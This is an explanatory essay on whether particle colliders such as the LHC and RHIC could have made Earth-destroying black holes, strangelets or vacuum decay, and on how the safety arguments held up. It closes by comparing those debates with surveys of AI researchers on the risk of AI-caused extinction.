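A black hole made by a cosmic ray keeps moving in the ray's direction. If it has the largest mass the LHC could produce, 14 TeV, it travels at very nearly the speed of light, with a total energy at least 7,500 times its rest energy. In the LHC, the motions of the two colliding protons largely cancel. Most black holes made there would still move faster than 11 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth, but a few might be slow enough to stay. So even if billions of fast black holes had passed through the Earth harmlessly, a slow one could still be dangerous.

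Quarks have electric charge, so most black holes formed from two quarks would be charged too, and matter slows a charged black hole as it slows any charged particle. Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV and that the Sun would stop those of well over 100 TeV. Both bodies would have collected vast numbers of them and have survived, so a dangerous black hole would have to be neutral. Only gravity would slow a neutral black hole, and its characteristic stopping distance in material as dense as the Earth is about 3 million kilometres, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. The Sun could not stop it either.

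It is hard to see how a black hole could be both neutral and stable. It could lose its charge by the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles out of empty space. But that mechanism depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, which would make the black hole evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but does not evaporate. They assumed that one exists anyway, and spent most of their paper working out what would follow.

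### White dwarfs and neutron stars

Physicists pessimistically assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as physics allows inside the Earth and as slowly as physics allows inside stars.

A black hole trapped in the Earth would begin far smaller than an atomic nucleus. To grow, it has to overcome the electric forces holding a nucleus in place, and at first its reach is so short that it seldom encounters one. Once its reach exceeds the width of an atom, many atoms fall in together, and the surrounding matter flows towards it like a fluid. How long it takes to consume the Earth depends mainly on the distance at which gravity changes from a stronger short-range form to the ordinary inverse-square law. If the change happens within about 20 nanometres, most of the growth relies on ordinary gravity, which is so weak that the Sun would die before the Earth was consumed. If the stronger gravity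 extends further, the Earth might be consumed much sooner.

Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. A white dwarf is the remnant of a dead star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. It is thousands of kilometres across, and the characteristic stopping distance near its centre is about 1.5 kilometres. In a neutron star, which is denser, the distance is less than a tenth of a millimetre. If cosmic rays produced dangerous black holes, some should have stopped inside these stars and consumed them. Giddings and Mangano calculate that white dwarfs would have been destroyed well within their known ages if the stronger gravity extends beyond about 1.5 nanometres, so their survival shows that no such black holes exist in that range. This overlaps with the range below 20 nanometres, where the Earth is safe because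 a black hole would grow too slowly.

The paper also goes through the possible numbers of dimensions.

| Dimensions of spacetime (D) | Shortest time for growth in the Earth | Fate of dense stars if such black holes existed |
|---|---|---|
| 5, with the largest extra dimension that experiments allow | A few hundred thousand years | White dwarfs would last no more than a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs would disappear about as quickly |
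| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years, depending on the black hole's mass | Massive white dwarfs would disappear within about 80 million years |
| 8 to 11 | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars would disappear within about 10 million years of trapping one |

With seven or more dimensions, a black hole would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth in the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. The safety argument depends on white dwarfs only if there are five or six dimensions. These are also the cases in which a white dwarf stops a black hole most easily, because gravity is strong over a longer range.

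The evidence from white dwarfs depends on stars that are old, have about the mass of the Sun or more, and have weak magnetic fields. Black holes might pass through a less massive star, and a strong magnetic field drains a cosmic ray's energy before it reaches the surface. Giddings and Mangano list eight suitable stars from astronomers' surveys, several of them more than a billion years old. They calculate that even if all high-energy cosmic rays were iron nuclei, more than 5,000 black holes would have lodged in a star like these every 10 million years, and a single one would be enough to destroy the star.

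Neutron stars provide a further but less certain check. Their magnetic fields are so strong that few cosmic rays reach them with enough energy to make a black hole. But many neutron stars orbit close to an ordinary companion star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which could then fly into the neutron star unaffected by the magnetic field. The estimate depends on how many of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons, which astronomers did not know for certain. Giddings and Mangano acknowledge that this does not exclude every possible scenario. The doubt matters little for the Earth, because neutron stars are the main evidence only where D, the number of spacetime dimensions, is 8 or more, and in those cases a black hole would take far longer than the Sun's lifetime to threaten the Earth.

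They concluded that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever". *Probing the Improbable* cites the paper as an example of limiting a risk with several sub-arguments rather than one. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, applied the same method to a proposed 100 TeV collider. By the formula above, a cosmic ray needs about 5 × 10^18 eV to match such a machine, about 50 times as much as for the LHC but still well within the range that detectors have recorded.

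### Plaga's objection

Rainer Plaga accepted the calculations but disputed the assumptions. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at the normal rate and black holes that do not evaporate at all. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) described an intermediate case, using a model from physicists Casadio and Harms in which a small black hole radiates very weakly at first and more strongly as it gains mass. Such a black hole could live long enough to start growing. Eventually the pressure of its radiation would hold back the matter falling in, a balance that astronomers call the Eddington limit, and the black hole would then neither grow nor shrink.

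In Plaga's worked example, the black hole reaches a mass of about one kilogram in less than three milliseconds. It then gives off 5 × 10^16 watts, which is 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior, or the energy of a large hydrogen bomb every second. Near the surface it would devastate CERN and its surroundings, and deeper down it would heat the planet and set off earthquakes. But in a white dwarf, the same black hole would be too faint for astronomers to detect and would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. The survival of white dwarfs would therefore not prove that such a black hole is harmless on Earth.

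Giddings and Mangano replied the same month, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), that Plaga had overstated the power by a factor of 10^23. By Hawking's theory, a black hole's output depends on its radius. At the radius Plaga assumed, a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, the output is about 0.1 microwatts. They said he had calculated the power from the black hole's mass, using a formula that assumes the ordinary four-dimensional relation between mass and radius, which fails badly for an object like this one. A four-dimensional black hole of the masses he considered would be at least a hundred trillion times narrower. His scenario produced far stronger radiation than Hawking's theory predicts, even though it had assumed the radiation would be weaker.

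In a revised version of his paper, Plaga answered that his critics had missed the point. He had taken his formula from Casadio and Harms, and had used the four-dimensional one only to set its overall level. He is right that his critics judged his model partly by the standard theory it was meant to replace. But he does not answer their main objection. The overall level produces the dangerous power, and he sets it at a mass where his black hole is nowhere near the size that the four-dimensional formula assumes. Casadio and colleagues argued in 2009 that their own model did not lead to catastrophic growth. The growth Plaga feared required a critical mass in the model of more than about 10 tonnes, which by his account they called "physically unreasonable". He replied that experiments had not excluded such values.

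Plaga also raised an objection that does not depend on black holes radiating in an unusual way. Giddings and Mangano counted only black holes with a mass at least three times the Planck energy, because nobody can reliably calculate how lighter ones behave. Plaga pointed out that the LHC might still make lighter ones, and that they might interact so weakly with matter that they escape from white dwarfs. The reply of August 2008 does not address this objection, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also notes that the reply answered only some of his arguments. The gap is real but narrow, because a dangerous black hole would have to survive despite the general quantum argument that it should decay, lose its charge, pass through a white dwarf and still grow quickly inside the Earth.

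Plaga wanted CERN to raise the collider's energy in steps. He also wanted it to watch for long-lived black holes while the machine ran, because CERN planned to record and analyse only about one collision in ten million.

### The limits for strangelets

The case against strangelets was similar, but here physicists put numbers on the risk. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven panel's report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet to be dangerous. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision of heavy nuclei would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would need a negative charge, because ordinary nuclei are positive and would repel a positive one. The panel thought each of these unlikely and knew of no plausible reason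 to expect a collision to make a dangerous strangelet.

The panel then looked for evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly, and both the rays and the surface contain iron. Iron nuclei have collided there about 10^28 times, at energies that older accelerators had already reached, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. To apply the lunar evidence to RHIC, the panel had to make assumptions about how strangelets form and how fast they move, since a fast one might break up in the lunar soil before it could do any harm.

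In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN theorists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz deliberately made the worst assumption about speed, that collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding nuclei. The Moon gives no useful limit in that case, so they turned to cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where the motions can cancel as they do in a collider. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the clouds that form new stars. Each affected star would later blow up in something like a supernova, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Jaffe and colleagues describe a loophole in this argument too. A strangelet might decay before it reached a star but still last long enough on Earth to cause a disaster.

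*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives the limits from both papers for RHIC's planned ten years. The last column shows each limit multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | About 0.1 |
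| Survival of the Moon, two less favourable sets of assumptions | 2 in a million; 1 in 100,000 | 12,000; 60,000 |
| Rate of supernovae, if the Earth's destruction is quick | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Rate of supernovae, if it takes up to a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

The limit on the risk of vacuum decay requires no assumption about speed and is far lower. Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would trigger it at less than 2 in 10^26, even allowing for how rare gold is among cosmic rays.

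By 2008 Ellis and colleagues could use years of data from RHIC to assess the LHC. The data fitted a simple model in which particles boil off the collision as if from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would melt at a small fraction of that temperature, so they compared the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC was less likely than RHIC to make a strangelet, because its collisions would be at least as hot and would leave fewer of the protons and neutrons from which one could form.

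### Kent's criticism

Adrian Kent used his figure of 120 expected deaths to object to the claim that limits like these were reassuring by themselves, though he did not think that RHIC would destroy the Earth. A chance of one in 50 million sounds tiny because most people ignore a risk of that size to their own lives.

As Kent is careful to say, a limit is the highest risk the evidence allows, not an estimate of the true risk. The Moon's survival is compatible with a true risk of exactly zero, and the risk was zero if current theory is right. But someone who offers a limit as sufficient reassurance must be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is that high. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent replied that risk analysts normally do this, and that if anything they count one disaster that kills many people as worse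 than the same number of separate deaths.

Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz thought it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years. Their limit allowed a risk of up to 2 in 100 million for each run, and these risks add up to about one. The limit therefore allowed a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven report described the same limit as 10^8 times lower than safety required, which implies that a near-certain catastrophe would be acceptable. After Kent's criticism, the panel dropped such remarks and rested its case on theory.

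Kent's ceiling of one in a quadrillion per year came from British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. A disaster that killed six billion people would kill about a billion times as many, so he divided the permitted risk by a billion. This standard can be challenged because it leaves out the benefits of research, as Kent partly concedes, and might forbid a great deal if applied to everything people do. His point about the 120 deaths is harder to dispute, because it depends only on the judgement that nobody would have approved RHIC if that many deaths were expected.

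None of this applies to the theoretical case against strangelets, which Kent left aside. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he took the role of a team assigned to find flaws in a safety case and examined only the arguments from observation. He accepted that theory and observation together might be reassuring enough even if neither was alone, but warned that they are not independent, since a mistake in the theory could also undermine the limits drawn from the Moon and the stars. His calculation has no direct counterpart for black holes at the LHC, because Giddings and Mangano gave no probability to multiply. If their reasoning is sound, the danger is negligible, so the remaining risk comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

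## Did the collider's safe running prove the physicists right?

Giddings and Mangano could not include in their calculation the chance that the calculation itself was wrong. The LHC has run safely since 2009, with long breaks, but a safe run is weak evidence about a small risk. Most of the grounds for confidence still come from the arguments physicists made beforehand.

### How much confidence was justified in advance?

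Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Probing the Improbable* in the year the LHC started. They pointed out that when an expert calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, this is the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall chance, which is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

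where X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, is the figure in the safety report. P(X|not A) is the probability of disaster if the argument has a serious flaw.

Suppose a report puts the risk at 10^-20. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is only one in 1,000. Then

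P(X) = (10^-20 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. That is a hundred trillion times the figure in the report, and practically all of it comes from the second term. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, it amounts to 6,500 expected deaths. Making the calculated risk even smaller would not help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^-40. With 10^-40 in the formula, the answer is still one in a million.

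The figure of one in 1,000 is a guess, but Ord and colleagues had some evidence that it is reasonable. They cited an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they give. Physicists with months to check their work should do better, but the paper that used supernovae to put an upper limit on the risk from RHIC took about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step adds up to about a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument.

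A calculation with correct arithmetic can still give a wrong answer if the model or theory behind it is wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected lithium-7's contribution. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

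The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues showed that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume it was that low without a further argument, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final word.

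It seems possible to argue that a disaster was unlikely even if the physicists' safety argument was flawed. A flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. It only leaves us with the reasons we already had for expecting a disaster, and for black holes those were weak. For a disaster to happen, space would need extra dimensions of the right size, and the black hole would have to be stable, lose its charge and grow quickly. Still, somebody has to make and defend this judgement about physics, and the figure in a safety report does not include it.

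Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, rejected this whole way of thinking in a reply to a writer who had warned that the LHC might destroy the world in some way that nobody had thought of. He distinguished probabilities based on sound principles and recorded frequencies, as for coin tosses and lotteries, from subjective ones, which he thought it "folly" to use as a guide to action. He warned that if unknown dangers were reason enough to stop something, people could just as easily demand a ban on vaccines or mobile phones by saying "you never know". His criticism applies to P(X|not A), for which nobody has any data, and to figures like 10^-40, which do not come from counting disasters. It applies less well to the chance of a flaw, because people can count retractions and dosing errors.

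Ord and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answered that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. A collider is different because physicists could describe how it might cause such a disaster.

The physicists' best protection against a hidden mistake was having more than one argument. Giddings and Mangano had three: black holes should evaporate, any that lasted should be charged and so stop inside the Earth, and white dwarfs have survived. A disaster would require all three to fail. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If the chance of disaster in that case is also one in 1,000, the overall chance is one in a trillion.

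That result depends heavily on the three arguments failing independently. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that a single mistake defeats all three. The overall risk is then about one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times higher. Plaga's weakly radiating black hole shows how arguments could fail together. If his calculation had held up, it would have defeated both the evaporation argument and the white dwarf argument.

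But the arguments for the LHC's safety were about as separate as one could hope for, because the argument that black holes would evaporate comes from quantum theory and the other relies on observations of white dwarfs. They justified very high confidence, though not odds of disaster as low as 10^-40.

### How much a safe run adds

The LHC's safe running barely helps us tell whether the total risk was zero or 1 per cent. A safe run was certain if the risk was zero, and still 99 per cent likely if it was 1 per cent.

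The table shows the effect on someone who starts by giving a 50 per cent chance to "no risk" and 50 per cent to a particular level of risk.

| Level of risk considered | Chance of a safe run at that level | Belief in "no risk" after a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 50.00003% |
| 1% | 99% | 50.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% |

The collider's safe running is strong evidence only against critics who thought disaster likely. Plaga wrote of a residual risk, and Kent complained that the limits on the risk were not low enough. Neither predicted that the Earth would be destroyed, so its survival is little evidence against what they said. It would take about 300 separate experiments, all of them safe, to favour "no risk" over "a 1 per cent risk each time" by 20 to 1.

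The table is also based on the assumption that a disaster would have happened by now. If spacetime has six dimensions, a trapped black hole would take at least tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. Seventeen years of safety are no evidence against a danger that slow, and the argument against it is still that white dwarfs have survived.

A safe run is more useful for deciding whether to keep the collider on than for judging the decision to start it. Suppose that in 2008 there was a 1 per cent chance that the laws of physics make the collider's collisions quickly fatal. After trillions of harmless collisions, we can rule out that possibility, and further collisions at the same energy don't carry that risk. But we haven't learned that 1 per cent was the wrong figure in 2008, or that it was right to take the chance.

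### Can survivors learn from their own survival?

Some philosophers and scientists would say that even the table treats survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is. If the LHC had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it. So anyone who looks back on an experiment of this kind will find that it went well, however dangerous it was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to record them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses the example of a huge volcanic eruption. We might expect such a catastrophe in the future, but we cannot expect to find traces of a past one that would have prevented us from existing.

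The same effect weakens part of the cosmic-ray argument. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-destroying events are rare. They reasoned that even if such events sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a region that had escaped.

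They avoided the problem partly by looking at objects that could have been destroyed without killing us. If another planet in the solar system had become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, astronomers would still detect its gravity. This has not happened to any planet from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years. A white dwarf could also have been destroyed long ago without harming anyone here, so selection does not explain why astronomers still see so many.

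Vacuum decay needs a different method, because a bubble of new vacuum would expand at the speed of light and nobody would see it coming. For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that regions of space are destroyed at random, once every τ years on average. A region then survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ), and the share of observers whose planet formed at time t is proportional to

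f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form. If τ is short, the second factor shrinks so quickly that nearly all observers live on planets that formed early, and a latecomer like the Earth would be very unusual. From astronomers' estimates of f(t), Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95 per cent confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9 per cent confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion.

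They then used this to calculate an upper limit on the risk from colliders. The Brookhaven report suggested that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. So if nature destroys a region at most once in a billion years, the risk from colliders is at most one in a trillion per year.

Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the method contains a basic error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that forms early, so the date of the Earth's formation gives no information about the rate. The factor e^(−t/τ) belongs in the formula only if a disaster also stops planets from forming in the same place afterwards, which an asteroid or a passing black hole would not do.

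Kent is right about most disasters, but vacuum decay is an exception. It would leave nowhere for later planets to form, and it is the one danger for which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the date the Earth formed. Kent's objection to their figure for colliders is harder to answer. On the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions, nature triggers disasters only ten times as often as a collider, which would raise their limit from one in a trillion per year to one in 10 billion. He also did not accept that one in a trillion was "reassuringly small", because it is 1,000 times the ceiling he had derived from the rules on radiation.

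*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that selection also distorts the record of disasters that humans can survive, so people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate how likely they are. In one of its examples, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each period, and humans survive only one eruption in ten. Survivors' records would show eruptions in only about one period in 11, so the true chance is 5.5 times what those records suggest.

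Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but thinks it leaves out half the evidence. If people have survived many periods, that is itself a reason to think that eruptions are rare. He shows that this lowers the estimated risk by as much as the selection effect raises it, so the records are a good guide after all. An online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also opposes the correction, though its author claims to be "extremely uncertain".

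Thomas's main example compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill studies the Earth's history, finds no fatal eruptions, and reasonably concludes that they are unlikely. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth. Thomas sees no reason for Jack to draw a different conclusion just because he could not have been there to observe a fatal eruption. In his view, what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had different evidence.

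Thomas's view seems more plausible for the LHC. If survival is no evidence, someone who was 99 per cent sure in 2008 that the collider would destroy the Earth within a year can be just as sure today that it was almost certain to kill everyone and that we were extremely lucky. Jill would not believe that, and it is hard to see why anyone on Earth should. But the dispute makes almost no difference to someone who put the risk at 1 per cent. On Thomas's view, a safe run is slightly less likely if the risk was 1 per cent than if there was none, and on the opposing view it is equally likely in both cases.

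### What the collider found

Physicists have also gathered more ordinary evidence by looking for microscopic black holes in the LHC's collisions, and they have found none. The two main searches, one at each of the LHC's large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, look for different signs.

A black hole well above the Planck energy should evaporate into many energetic particles that fly off in all directions. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons*, looked for such bursts in proton collisions at 13 TeV from 2016 to 2018. It found no significant excess over what ordinary processes would produce. At 95 per cent confidence, this excludes black holes with masses below 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model.

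A black hole close to the Planck energy should instead break up into just two particles. The ATLAS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states*, looked for an electron or a muon opposite a jet of other particles in collisions at 13.6 TeV from 2022 to 2024. It expected ordinary processes to produce about 1.5 electron events and 3 muon events with a combined mass above 5 TeV, and it found one and three. The heaviest had a combined mass of 5.5 TeV. The search excludes these black holes below 8.6 to 9.4 TeV if there are two to six large extra dimensions, and below 7.2 TeV if there is a single warped extra dimension.

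The limits on black-hole masses have risen considerably since the machine's early years. *Search for microscopic black holes in pp collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2012) excluded masses only up to 3.8 to 5.3 TeV, and *Search for black holes and sphalerons in high-multiplicity final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2018) raised the limit to 10.1 TeV. The collider can put 13.6 TeV into a collision, so not much of the range it can reach is left to exclude.

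These results count against theories in which extra dimensions make gravity strong at a few TeV. Only such theories gave a reason to expect black holes at the LHC, so the results are also evidence that the feared objects never formed. But both searches were for the debris of a black hole that decays at once, and the critics feared one that does not decay. It would produce no burst of particles and no electron opposite a jet, so neither search would have detected it. CMS did test one model that leaves a stable remnant, but only after the black hole has radiated.

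The searches also did not test the physicists' main safety arguments. If the LHC has made no black holes, nobody has watched one evaporate there or learned whether a stable one would grow as slowly as Giddings and Mangano calculated. The results are also not evidence about strangelets, which people feared that collisions between heavy nuclei might produce. The sphalerons in the titles of the CMS papers are transitions between equally stable states of empty space, so failing to find them is no evidence about vacuum decay.

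### Being right and having good reasons

RHIC shows how easily people can be right without fully sound reasons. It ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for observation selection effects. Kent reports that the US government authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the Brookhaven panel's first report, which contained mistaken remarks about risk that the panel later removed. As far as he knew, the laboratory never sought a new authorisation or drew the public's attention to the change, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

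None of this made RHIC dangerous. The panel had separate theoretical grounds for ruling out a disaster, which may well have been sufficient. But RHIC would have run just as safely with a perfect safety case or with none at all. The same is true of the LHC, whose safety case was much better.

Calling the LHC scare a false alarm means claiming that the danger was not real. The collider's safe running doesn't establish that, because the Earth could also have survived a real danger by luck. We can rule out luck because of the physicists' arguments, above all the one based on white dwarfs, so the precedent depends on their good reasons as well as their correct answer. Anyone who extends the precedent to another technology has to show that the people who call that technology safe have reasons of similar quality.

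## Did the warnings come from outsiders then and from insiders now?

One reply to the collider comparison is that outsiders feared the LHC, whereas many of the people who fear AI are building it. This is roughly right, but several distinguished physicists helped to start the collider scares, even though none of them thought a disaster likely. And for years the best-known warnings about AI also came from people outside the industry, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

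### Who raised the alarm about the colliders

Accounts differ on what Walter Wagner did for a living. *Scientific American* describes him as a retired radiation safety officer, but Dacey (2010), in *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*, calls him a high-school physics teacher. *Disaster caused by Heavy Ion Collisions at RHIC?*, a set of notes from the University of Frankfurt, describes him as a physicist who moved into botany. None of the three accounts describes him as a working particle physicist.

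Wagner's 1999 letter was much milder than his later lawsuits. Smith (1999), in *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?*, copied the letter to a physics mailing list after a student asked a teacher whether Brookhaven had cancelled its experiment for fear of a black hole. Wagner wrote that a tiny black hole might devour the planet "within minutes", but that, by his own calculations, RHIC did not have enough energy to make one. He added that his calculations might be wrong, and asked whether the collider was "for certain below the threshold".

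Luis Sancho, a plaintiff in the 2008 lawsuit over the LHC, described himself to the court as a "leading researcher in the field of Time Theory". Otto Rössler had a far stronger academic record, though not in particle physics. According to Johnson, he trained in immunology, became a pioneer of chaos theory, published more than 300 papers and held professorial posts in subjects from chemistry to theoretical physics. Rössler acknowledged that the warning came from "a group almost devoid of credentials in the field". Two major journals rejected his work. CERN's scientists never answered him formally, but the laboratory arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to comment. Nicolai found the argument invalid and internally inconsistent.

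Rainer Plaga was the closest to an insider among the people who opposed CERN's plans for the start-up. He had worked as an astrophysicist at a Max Planck institute and was by then a civil servant at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, though he wrote as a private individual. He called Giddings and Mangano's safety paper "excellent" and accepted that microscopic black holes are probably unstable in principle. He claimed only that CERN had not ruled out a disaster.

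Physicists were the first to describe the dangers the critics feared, usually while asking whether those dangers were real. In 1983 Piet Hut, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Martin Rees asked in the journal *Nature* how stable empty space is, and Hut then wrote a paper on whether disturbing it was safe. Steven Giddings helped to predict that the LHC might make black holes, and later said he took up the safety question because his prediction had prompted so many worried inquiries.

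Frank Wilczek brought strangelets to the public's attention. In his reply to Wagner, he said that scientists must take such possibilities "very seriously", even remote ones, because a mistake could be devastating. He gave the example of Enrico Fermi and others, who had considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He then gave two reasons for calm, the cosmic-ray argument and the fact that physicists had studied similar conditions closely enough to trust their theories.

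Wagner had asked only about black holes, but Wilczek also brought up strangelets, and compared the feared chain reaction to "ice-9", a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. He immediately added that strangelets, if they exist, "are not aggressive" and would start out very small. Wong writes in *The Safety of Strangelets* that the exchange "sparked a wave of newspaper stories". So one of the most effective alarms in the affair came from a leading physicist who was trying to reassure people. The American Institute of Physics reported in its magazine in January 2000 that even the physicists who had raised the scenarios recognised them as extremely remote.

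Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, was another insider who went public. He had been secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' movement against nuclear weapons, and had accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth*, called the probability of a disaster at RHIC "of course tiny", but he objected to how his colleagues were handling it. The safety reports sometimes seemed to him biased towards reassuring people, and most of the colleagues he spoke to in private seemed to care more about public relations than about complete objectivity. He wanted two teams of experts, a blue team to assess the danger neutrally and a red team to try its hardest to prove the experiment dangerous. He thanked Adrian Kent by name but left his other colleagues anonymous, so that nobody would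 think they agreed with him.

Rees returned to the colliders in a later book. Gizmodo's *We Regret to Inform You the Large Hadron Collider Will Not Annihilate Earth* called what he proposed a "tired, much-debunked doomsday theory" and quoted Freya Blekman, a physicist who works on the LHC, as saying it was "effectively impossible". But Rees had also said that he was not losing sleep over the collider. He, Wilczek, Calogero and Kent all thought the question worth asking, but none of them expected the Earth to be destroyed.

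### How united were the physicists?

Johnson found nobody in the particle-physics community proper who said openly that the LHC might be unsafe, although nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports that the people at CERN "never had any doubts", even while members of the public were telephoning the laboratory in tears.

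Johnson is not sure how much weight the agreement deserves. He argues that physicists with private doubts had little reason to voice them. If they spoke out and nothing happened, colleagues would laugh at them and might deny them tenure or reject their papers. If disaster came, they would have little time to benefit from being right. Johnson thinks this might have kept people quiet even if they put the risk at one in 20 or one in five, though he saw no sign that the real risk was anywhere near that high. He also describes John Ellis's talk at CERN in August 2008, in which Ellis asked the audience to raise their hands if they thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then reminded them that he was holding a laser.

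Ellis was laughing when he said it, so this is thin evidence of intimidation. Kent and Calogero also show that a physicist could criticise the safety reports in public, and William Unruh published his doubts about whether black holes evaporate. These physicists complained about bias, loose reasoning or an unproven theory, not about a danger they privately thought was large. But Johnson has a point that silence alone is weak evidence of safety. If nobody at CERN had published a calculation, the lack of worry among its 9,000 physicists would have done little to show that the collider was safe.

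### What surveys of AI researchers found

No such agreement exists about AI. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published peer-reviewed work on AI took part in the largest of the well-known surveys. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gives the result most people remember, but the headline is slightly wrong because the question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power short of extinction. About 68 per cent of those surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but roughly half of that group still gave extinction some chance.

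The answers depended on the wording. When the researchers asked about AI causing such an outcome, the median was 5 per cent. When they asked other participants about the same outcome arising because humans could not control AI, the median was 10 per cent. These probabilities are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome and so cannot be more likely to cause it than AI in general. It seems that many respondents had no settled figure in mind, and that mentioning a loss of control made a catastrophe easier to imagine. The researchers themselves said that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

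Professional "superforecasters", who have a good record of forecasting, have given lower figures than AI experts. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reported on a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. A sceptic can fairly say that the forecasters were the specialists here, because the tournament tested forecasting. But they may have given lower figures because they knew less about the technology, and neither group will learn before 2100 who was right.

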